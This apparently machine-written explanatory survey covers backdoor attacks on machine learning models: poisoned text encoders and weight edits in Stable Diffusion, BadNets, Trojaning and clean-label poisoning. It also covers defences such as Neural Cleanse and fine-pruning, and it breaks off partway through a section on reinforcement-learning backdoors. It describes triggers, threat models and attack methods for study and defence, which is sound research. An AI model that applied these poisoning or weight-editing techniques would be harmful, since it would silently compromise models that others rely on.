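# Backdoor attacks on text-to-image diffusion models: from image classifiers to generative models

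## What a backdoor is and how a text-to-image diffusion model works

A text-to-image model makes an image from a written description, called the prompt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into a model, during training or by editing its weights (the numbers that training sets). The behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger, a signal that the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The backdoor target is the output that the attacker wants when the trigger is present.

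*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors on image classifiers, and researchers began applying them to text-to-image models in late 2022. An early example, *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), altered one component of Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights anyone can download. The altered model drew boats on a lake when asked to, but if the prompt contained a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same on screen as the Latin letter, it drew the singer Rick Astley instead. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps.

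### Triggers, targets and neighbouring attacks

Almost anything that a prompt can contain can serve as a trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a study of detection methods, covers these pairs among others:

| Trigger in the prompt | Backdoor target |
|---|---|
| a zero-width space, invisible on screen | a small picture patched into part of the image |
| "I like this photo." | a small picture patched into part of the image |
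| "migmnekko" | a picture of a "hacker" that fills the whole image |
| "beautiful dog" | a zebra in place of the dog |

A classifier outputs only a label, so an attacker can only make it output a wrong one, but an image generator gives the attacker more options. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes five types of target: a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also tests a changed action, where the figures in a scene stay the same but do something else.

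Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. It is one way to install a backdoor, but an attacker with access to the weights can install one without poisoned data. Poisoning can also cause harm without a trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes two such forms. Availability poisoning lowers a model's performance on everything, as when attackers send a spam filter junk messages full of ordinary words until it starts blocking legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs. A model that draws a cat whenever anyone asks for a dog has a fault but no backdoor, because every user who asks for a dog will get a cat.

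Poisoned examples are either dirty-label or clean-label. A dirty-label example has a label or caption that does not match the image, such as a picture of a cat captioned "a dog". In a clean-label example, the label or caption is correct, and the attacker chooses or subtly alters the image instead. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they do not require control over the labels, which attackers often lack.

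To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a finished, unaltered model and searches for a small change to an input that makes the model fail. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". Jailbreaks of image generators also require no change to the model. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as altered inputs that get unsafe content past a safety checker. With a backdoor, the attacker changes the model first and can then pick the trigger freely.

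A backdoor is harder to distinguish from a model's ordinary behavior when the trigger is a look-alike letter. Struppek and colleagues started from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can bias the images an unaltered model generates. A strange image from a prompt containing a Cyrillic "o" is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until someone has run the same prompt through a clean copy of the model.

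### The attacker's two aims

Write $G^*$ for the clean model, $\tilde{G}$ for the backdoored one, $p$ for a prompt without the trigger and $p \oplus \tau$ for the same prompt with the trigger $\tau$ inserted. The attacker wants two conditions to hold:

1. Attack success: for nearly every $p$, the image $\tilde{G}(p \oplus \tau)$ shows the backdoor target.
2. Clean performance: for every $p$, the images from $\tilde{G}(p)$ are distributed like those from $G^*(p)$.

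The second condition compares distributions because a generator makes a different image from each random starting point. In Gu and colleagues' original version for classifiers, the user accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out test images reaches a threshold $a^*$, so the attacker must keep accuracy at or above $a^*$ without having seen those images. On triggered inputs, the model must give a different label from the one an honestly trained model would give.

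Together, the conditions explain why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. Test prompts do not contain the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it. The conditions also limit the attacker's choice of trigger. It must be rare in normal use, as NIST notes, because a common word would constantly activate the backdoor and break the second condition. Published attacks do not always follow this rule. The triggers tested in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) include "beautiful cat" and "cool car", which a user might well type by chance.

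Someone has to put the trigger into the prompt, and this may be the attacker or an unsuspecting user. An attacker may want, for example, a harmless-looking prompt to pass a filter and still produce a pornographic image. Chen and colleagues point out that users copy prompts from untrusted sources, and that tools which rewrite or "enhance" prompts can insert a rare string that nobody notices.

### Three threat models

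A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attackers' goals are much the same across this field, but their access differs a great deal, and most disagreements about how serious an attack is stem from these differences in access.

In the first threat model, the attacker trains the model for the victim. The victim specifies the network, hands over the training data and receives finished weights. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can add examples, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. For text-to-image models, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) considers untrustworthy cloud platforms and outside contractors as the attackers.

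In the second, the attacker downloads a clean model, installs the backdoor and uploads the altered weights as if they were the original. Struppek and colleagues imagine a poisoned text encoder (the part that reads the prompt) spreading through look-alike web addresses or malicious code repositories. Their attacker needs the clean encoder and a small collection of text, and knows nothing about the encoder's original training data or the system in which the victim will use it. If the victim fine-tunes the downloaded model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, this could remove the backdoor, but text encoders are usually used unchanged.

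In the third case, the attacker only supplies data. Someone else collects images and captions, including some from the attacker, and trains a model on them without malicious intent. The attacker cannot choose the training procedure, check the result before release, or repair clean performance if the poison damages it. Lin and colleagues' benchmark includes one such attack, BiBadDiff, which mislabels part of the training set and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

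A study's title does not reliably indicate its threat model. Zhai and colleagues use "data poisoning" in their title, but their attack requires more than posting images on the web. The attacker controls the model's training process and adds a term to the training objective to preserve its performance on clean inputs.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic method for images without prompts. It begins by destroying images. Starting from a training image $x_0$, a fixed procedure adds a little random noise at each of $T$ steps, and a shortcut gives the noisy image at any step $t$ directly:

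$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the multiplier on the original image ends at about 0.006, so the final $x_T$ is almost pure noise.

A neural network, the denoiser, then learns to recognise the noise. Each round of training goes as follows:

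1. Pick a training image and a step $t$ at random.
2. Draw noise $\epsilon$ and mix it into the image by the formula above.
3. Have the denoiser predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy image and $t$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise.

Two changes turn this into the method behind Stable Diffusion, and both come from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. To save computation, an image encoder first compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, and all the adding and removing of noise happens there. The denoiser also receives the caption. The quantity that training minimises becomes

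$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ is the caption after the text encoder has turned it into vectors, $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training pairs, noise draws and steps.

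This loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true, so a poisoned pair counts in the average exactly as a clean one does. If enough pairs match pictures of cats with the words "a dog" and some odd character, the model has to treat that character as a sign of cats to predict the noise well on those pairs.

Generation runs the process backwards. The model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a scaled part of the prediction and repeats. In Ho and colleagues' version, one step is

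$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t\,\xi$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar{\alpha}_t/\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}$, and $\xi$ is a small dose of fresh noise, of size $\sigma_t$, that the last step omits. Later methods need far fewer steps; Lin and colleagues used 50 when they examined text-to-image models. The same denoiser does the work at every step, so a change to its weights can act on the image many times over.

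### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

A prompt such as "A dog on the bench", an example from Chen and colleagues, passes through several parts of the model in turn, and an attacker can exploit most of them.

The first component is the text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Before encoding, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pads them to a fixed length. A Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "о" look alike but have different character codes, so they produce different tokens. An attacker can retrain the encoder to turn a prompt with the Cyrillic letter into the vectors for "A bird on the bench". The denoiser still works normally, so it draws a bird. Stable Diffusion took its encoder ready-made from another project, so it is natural for users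 to download the encoder separately and easy for an attacker to offer a substitute.

The vectors reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the half-finished image, $K$ and $V$ come from the encoded prompt, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each region of the image has a weight for each token, which sets how much information it takes from that token. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes these weights as determining which parts of the prompt influence which regions. Learned matrices produce $K$ and $V$ from the text vectors, and an attacker can edit those matrices directly. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes one such attack, EvilEdit, which calculates the new values by formula and needs neither training nor data.

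Next is the denoiser as a whole, a U-Net in the older models. An attacker can fine-tune it on triggered prompts, as Zhai and colleagues did. At each step the model makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

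Here $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ is the encoded empty prompt, and $s \geq 1$ sets how strongly the image follows the text. The scale $s$ multiplies everything the prompt contributes, including the effect of any trigger.

Finally, the image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. It receives no text, so a trigger in the prompt could affect it only through the latent, and other components have been easier to attack.

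An attacker can also add a backdoor at two points outside this path. The first is the training data, which the attacker can alter before these parts are fully trained. The second is an adapter (often a LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation"), a small file of added weights that changes a large model's behaviour and that people share separately from the model. Chen and colleagues backdoored the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 by training adapters with less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameter count.

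Newer models keep this layout but enlarge the parts. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and has three text encoders. FLUX has two and HiDream-I1 has four. Most published work on text encoders concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only one, and the results may not carry over to a model that uses clean encoders alongside a poisoned one.

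### Measuring success and damage

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the backdoor target. For a classifier, it can be found by counting how often the model outputs the target label. For a generator, a person or another model must judge whether the target is in the picture, and the choice of judge affects the measured rate. When Lin and colleagues tested EvilEdit on turning dogs into cats, they measured a success rate of 37.1% with an image classifier as the judge and 61.1% with GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate suits generators at all, since the result has "a more qualitative character".

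The success rate also doesn't measure how well the rest of the image follows the prompt. As judged by GPT-4o, the Rickrolling attack had a 96.8% success rate on the same task but preserved only 5.5% of what else the prompts asked for, while EvilEdit preserved 85%. Rickrolling's low figure is expected because the version tested is designed to override the whole prompt, but a user would notice Rickrolling much sooner than EvilEdit.

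Two further scores serve mainly to check clean performance. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares generated images with real ones as groups. A standard image-recognition network converts every image to a list of features, and the score is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. Lower is better. The number depends on the choice of real images: one model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against test images. FID values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

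The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a text. CLIP converts both to vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which papers often multiply by 100. The score indicates clean performance when computed on clean prompts and attack success when computed between a triggered image and the target text.

These scores can show clear damage to a model. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a clean CLIP score of 15.8 and an FID of 48.70 for IBA, an attack that alters the text encoder. In Lin and colleagues' tests, EvilEdit had a clean CLIP score of 27.32 and an FID of 17.67. The set-ups differ, so the size of the gap means little, but a model that matches clean prompts as badly as IBA's would probably fail the attacker's second condition.

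### Poisoning rate and poison count

Studies report the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that are poisoned, or as a poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples. For example, 100 poisoned images make up 10% of a dataset of 1,000 images but only 0.00001% of a dataset of a billion.

A larger dataset makes an attack harder if the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the images, but not if a fixed number is enough. At a 10% rate, the attacker must supply 100 million images to poison a billion-image dataset. If the attack needs only 100 images regardless of the dataset's size, the growth of the dataset offers no protection. Lin and colleagues report both measures under the heading "data usage", with 10% for some attacks and 500 examples for others, so a reader could easily confuse them.

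### What different studies can show

Experiments in which the researcher alters the model show what a backdoor can do and how well it hides once an attacker has that access, but not how often attackers get it. Experiments in which the attacker only supplies data require much less access. Their results are established only for the training methods and dataset sizes that researchers tried, and those datasets are usually far smaller than a commercial model's. Studies of public datasets and model repositories can reveal opportunities for attack, or actual malicious files, outside the laboratory, but a search that finds none may have missed them. Tests of defences measure how well they detect and remove backdoors from attacks the testers chose, so a good result is weak evidence of how they would perform against an attack designed later.

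## The first experiments, on image classifiers

Attackers corrupted training data well before backdoors appeared in neural networks. Gu and colleagues recount that the early targets were spam filters, where attackers either poisoned the training data or wrote messages that evaded the trained filter. Researchers later extended these attacks to virus and intrusion detectors. An "allergy attack", for example, targets a detector that keeps learning from new traffic and makes it treat harmless traffic as a threat.

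Shen, Tople and Saxena came closer to a backdoor in 2016 by poisoning 10% of the training data in a system that many users train together. The system then misclassified a target class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues point out that a routine test would reveal this fault, because the model fails on ordinary inputs. BadNets may not have been the first work on backdoors in neural networks, since *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 journal paper by Geigel called "Neural network trojan".

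### BadNets on handwritten digits

In BadNets, the victim specifies the network's structure and the attacker can only set its weights. An attacker who could change the structure could easily add a part to detect the trigger and a final layer to choose between its output and the classifier's. Since the attacker can't do this, Gu and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network could learn both to classify images and to detect the trigger.

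The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The researchers copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies and changed the copies' labels. They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together.

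In one version of the attack, the attacker wants the network to label triggered images of one digit as another chosen digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

In the all-to-all version, the network should classify a triggered 3 as 4, a triggered 4 as 5, and so on. This is harder because the network must still recognise the digit to give the intended wrong answer. The attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network.

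The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, which is a high rate by the standards of later work. Adding more poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings, such as the step size, before the network would learn the poisoned data. An attacker who only supplies data cannot change these settings.

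### Traffic signs and the Post-it note

The second experiment used a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues trained it on a US dataset of 8,612 images. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted the triggers digitally onto the signs and relabelled the triggered stop signs as speed limits.

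The backdoored detectors misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for the clean detector. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed.

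In another version, the attacker wanted the detector to give any wrong label. The backdoored detector's accuracy on images with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. The clean detector scored 82.0% on the same kind of image, so little of the drop came from the square covering part of the sign.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a backdoor trained on digitally edited images can respond to a physical object, but they tested only one sign and report no success rate over different distances, angles or lighting.

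### Does the backdoor survive retraining?

Many users download a trained network and adapt it to a new task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who retrains the backdoored US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and trains the final layers from scratch for five Swedish categories. A backdoored model swapped in for the original might well reach such a user, since Gu and colleagues found gaps in how a popular repository verified its files.

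| Network for Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Built on a clean US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with backdoor neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The ordinary backdoor survived in a weaker form. Accuracy was 61.6% on triggered images, about 13 points lower than the 74.9% on clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the abstract of BadNets comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues identified the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before the user retrained the network. Accuracy on triggered images then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the clean network's 70.2% on the same images. On clean images, the strengthened network was less accurate than both the ordinary backdoored network and the clean network.

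The Swedish result is therefore weaker evidence than the stop-sign result. It shows a general loss of accuracy, and the attacker did not choose the retrained network's outputs. The user also left the layers containing the backdoor unchanged, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the user retrained the whole network.

### Why a network can hold a backdoor

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter responds to a particular visual pattern. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, possibly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. However, its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded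 to the trigger in the Swedish network.

Without the trigger, these neurons stay inactive and do not affect the answer, so a user cannot expose the backdoor by adding clean images to the validation set, the data used to check a model.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argue in *Fine-Pruning* that a network can learn the backdoor alongside its normal task because it has more capacity than the task needs. They found similar backdoor neurons in face and speech recognition networks. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give a reason in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* why training would use this spare capacity. In the poisoned data, the trigger alone is a strong sign of the target label, so a network that amplifies the trigger's signal makes fewer errors on that data.

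Separate neurons are common in these attacks but not necessary. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built backdoored networks in which clean and triggered images activated the same small set of neurons. Such a network can distinguish a triggered image by how strongly a neuron responds. This result does not contradict the spare-capacity explanation, but it means a defender cannot assume that the backdoor has its own neurons.

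### Attacking a finished model

BadNets requires the attacker to control training. In late 2017, several groups showed that attackers could succeed with less control. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) considers a vendor who sells a finished network with hidden behaviour. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) considers an outsider who alters and republishes someone else's network without any of its original training data.

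The Trojaning Attack adapts the trigger to the network. The attacker picks a shape, such as a logo, and a neuron inside the network that the pixels in that shape can strongly influence. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the shape's colours to maximise the neuron's value. In one illustration, that value rises from 0.1 with a plain logo to 10 with the adjusted one.

The attacker also needs substitutes for the missing training data. For each person a face recognition network can identify, the attacker starts from an average face and changes its pixels until the network assigns a high probability to that person. The resulting images rarely look like the person, but they help to preserve the network's normal behaviour during retraining. The attacker then retrains only the later layers, on these images with and without the trigger.

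Liu, Ma and colleagues tested five networks, which handled face recognition, speech recognition, age recognition, sentence sentiment and driving. Retraining took minutes to hours. The altered networks gave the attacker's chosen output on about 97% of triggered inputs, with an average of 2.35% additional test errors on the original data. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), later measured a larger loss of accuracy in two of the altered face recognition networks, which scored 70.8% and 71.4% on clean images, against 77.2% for the original. They had to draw their own test sample, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

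The attack doesn't need the data, but it limits the attacker's choice of trigger. Liu, Ma and colleagues report that an arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger because it had a small, uniform effect on most neurons, and strengthening that effect damaged the model's normal behaviour.

### Adding a few dozen images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set and can only add a small number of examples. This was the most important change for models trained on web data. They imagined the attacker as an insider at a company that collects photographs for a face recognition system, and tested the attack on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

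The attack that needs the fewest poisoned images uses one particular photograph as its trigger. The attacker adds five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise, under another person's name. Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated this ten times with different choices. Each time, the network assigned the false name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. However, the backdoor works only for images almost identical to the chosen one.

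A trigger that anyone can wear needs more examples. The main results, with edited images, were:

| Trigger | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | about 90% |
| Faint random pattern over the whole image | 115 | 97.4% |
| Faint cartoon (Hello Kitty) over the whole image | 115 | 83.0% |
| Faint black-framed glasses, large | 57 | 7.25% |

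The faint patterns made the poison hard to see. The attacker blended the random pattern into the training images at 20% strength and used 50% at test time. The attack needed about ten times as many examples with black-framed glasses as with purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

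They also tested real glasses on five friends, photographed from five angles. For each friend, the poisoned data included photographs of the other four wearing the glasses, plus edited images. With sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five friends after 40 poisoned examples, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well.

Fifty-seven images are less than 0.01% of this dataset, but they would be about a tenth of the images with the target's name, because the dataset averages about 470 images per person. Chen, Liu and colleagues also drew the same number of images for each person in every round of training, so adding more people to the dataset would not have diluted the poison within the target's class. The experiment shows that a small number of poisoned images can be enough, but the number needed probably depends on how many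 clean images of the target there are.

Simple checks failed to find the poison. Counting images per person did not reveal it because the clean dataset was already uneven. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poison in the two attacks tested. Starting from a network whose earlier layers had learned only from clean faces had mixed effects. The sunglasses then needed 230 examples to pass 90%, but the random pattern needed only 11.

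### Poison with correct labels

All the poisoned examples so far carry a false label, so a person who checks the dataset can spot the mislabelled photographs even if they miss a faint pattern. Clean-label attacks avoid this by using correctly labelled poison. Shafahi and colleagues used it in *Poison Frogs!* (2018) to cause errors chosen by the attacker without a trigger, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry applied the idea to backdoors in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

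Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images is a weak attack by itself. If a picture of a dog with a sticker is labelled "dog", the network can learn the label from the dog rather than the sticker. The attacker therefore has to alter the image so that the network relies less on its visible content, or so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a different image.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class, but the network represents it much as it would represent an image from another class with the trigger added. Someone inspecting the data sees neither a false label nor the trigger, which the attacker first reveals when using the backdoor. This kind of attack requires more knowledge than adding mislabelled photographs,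 because the attacker needs a network to compute the representations. Clean-label attacks on image generators must work with captions instead of class labels.

### The first defences

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning are early defences that became standard points of comparison. The first three depend on a fixed set of classes, because they either sort the training data by label or test every label in turn. These three methods cannot be applied directly to text-to-image models, which have no fixed set of classes, since their captions mostly differ from one another and their outputs are whole images.

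**Activation clustering** is for a defender who has the suspect data and can train on it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network reaches the same label for different reasons in clean and poisoned examples. A real speed-limit sign has the features of a speed limit, while a poisoned one has the features of a stop sign and a sticker. The method works as follows:

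1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activity of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Sort these records by label and split each label's records into two clusters.
4. Train a new network without a suspicious cluster and see how it classifies the examples left out. If it mostly assigns them to a different class, they are probably poison.

The last step is necessary because the clustering always produces two groups, even in clean data. On MNIST with 10% poison, the method separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also worked when Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class. For traffic signs, they tested only poisoning rates of 15% and above within the target class, because they could not install a backdoor with 10% or less. *An Overview of Backdoor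 Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a colour photograph.

**Spectral signatures** also sort the data by label, but they look for outliers instead of two clusters. For each label, Tran and colleagues compute the average representation $\bar{R}$ and the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most. Each example $x_i$, with representation $R(x_i)$, receives the score

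$$s_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again from scratch. Tran and colleagues prove that a suitable cut-off separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ limits how widely each group spreads, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. The smaller the share, the further apart the groups must be for the guarantee to hold.

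They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. When the training set included 250 or 500 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of test images containing the trigger. After they used the method to remove images and retrained the network, this rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's in the main results. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, which was too few to keep the backdoor working.

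Clean-label poison was much harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* includes a test in which 100 of 800 images were poisoned and the defender already knew which class to inspect. The method flagged 135 images, but in most of the class pairs tested, none of the flagged images was poisoned. The poisoned and clean representations overlapped, so they lacked the gap that the proof requires. The method is still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, still one label at a time.

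**Neural Cleanse** is for a user who has a finished network and some clean images but not the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues start from the fact that a backdoor creates a shortcut: a small patch is enough to turn any image into the target class. For each label $y_t$, they search for the smallest patch that has this effect by minimising

$$\ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

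over many clean images $x$. Here $A$ adds a patch with shape $m$ and colours $\Delta$, $f$ is the network, $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $y_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. A label whose patch is unusually small is suspect.

The method flagged all six backdoored networks in the main test and none of the clean ones, although it flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor in one face recognition network. The recovered patch was often close to the real trigger. For the Trojaning Attack, it was in a different place and about a tenth of the trigger's size or less, but it activated the same backdoor. Retraining with the recovered patch added to correctly labelled images cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in every network.

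The search takes longer as the number of labels grows. A full search took 5.2 hours for 1,283 people, which Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced to 1.3 hours by stopping unpromising searches early. Large triggers, or backdoors in many classes at once, could make the unusual label hard to distinguish from the others. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues add that methods of this kind assume a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the image's style.

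**Fine-pruning** does not need a list of classes. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg run clean inputs through a suspect network, remove the neurons that respond least and then fine-tune what remains on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can fail because backdoor neurons are inactive on clean inputs, so training has little reason to change them. The attack success rates on their copies of three published attacks were:

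| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Removing neurons without fine-tuning failed on networks that used the same neurons for clean and backdoor behaviour. Fine-tuning helped with these networks because clean data activated the shared neurons, so training could change them. Combining the two steps reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces and speech and 36.6% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign rate was higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success in that attack.

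Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested their defence only on convolutional networks and do not guarantee that it works against an attacker who prepares for it. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the defence quickly reduced normal accuracy in a network that classifies German traffic signs.

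## Experiments on reinforcement learning and federated learning

The BadNets attacker adds a trigger to training images and changes their labels. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found ways to install backdoors during reinforcement learning and federated learning, where it is not obvious how to apply this method. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so there are no labels to change. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own devices and a server averages the results, which cancels most of what any one participant changes.

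### Rewards in place of labels

At each step, the agent observes a state $s$ (in a video game, the picture on the screen), takes an action $a$ and receives a reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Many methods also train a second network to estimate the value $V(s)$, the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. Training then compares each action with this average:

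$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after taking action $a$, and $A$ is the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. An attacker who wants a particular action in triggered states has to give that action a high advantage there.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) plants backdoors in agents that learn to play Atari video games. The attacker sits between the agent and the game, and cannot change the network's structure or the learning algorithm. At regular intervals, the attacker puts a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen, then sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. The normal rewards also lie between −1 and 1, so the altered ones do not stand out by their size.

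The penalty is as necessary as the bonus. If every action in a triggered state earned +1, the value of the state would rise and no action would have an advantage over the others.

In the stronger attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half. The weaker attacker can change only what the agent sees and the rewards it receives. A client could face this weaker attack when training an agent in a simulator that the attacker built or tampered with. The attack still works because the agent explores as it learns. It eventually takes the target action in a triggered state by chance, receives a reward of +1 and becomes more likely to do so again.

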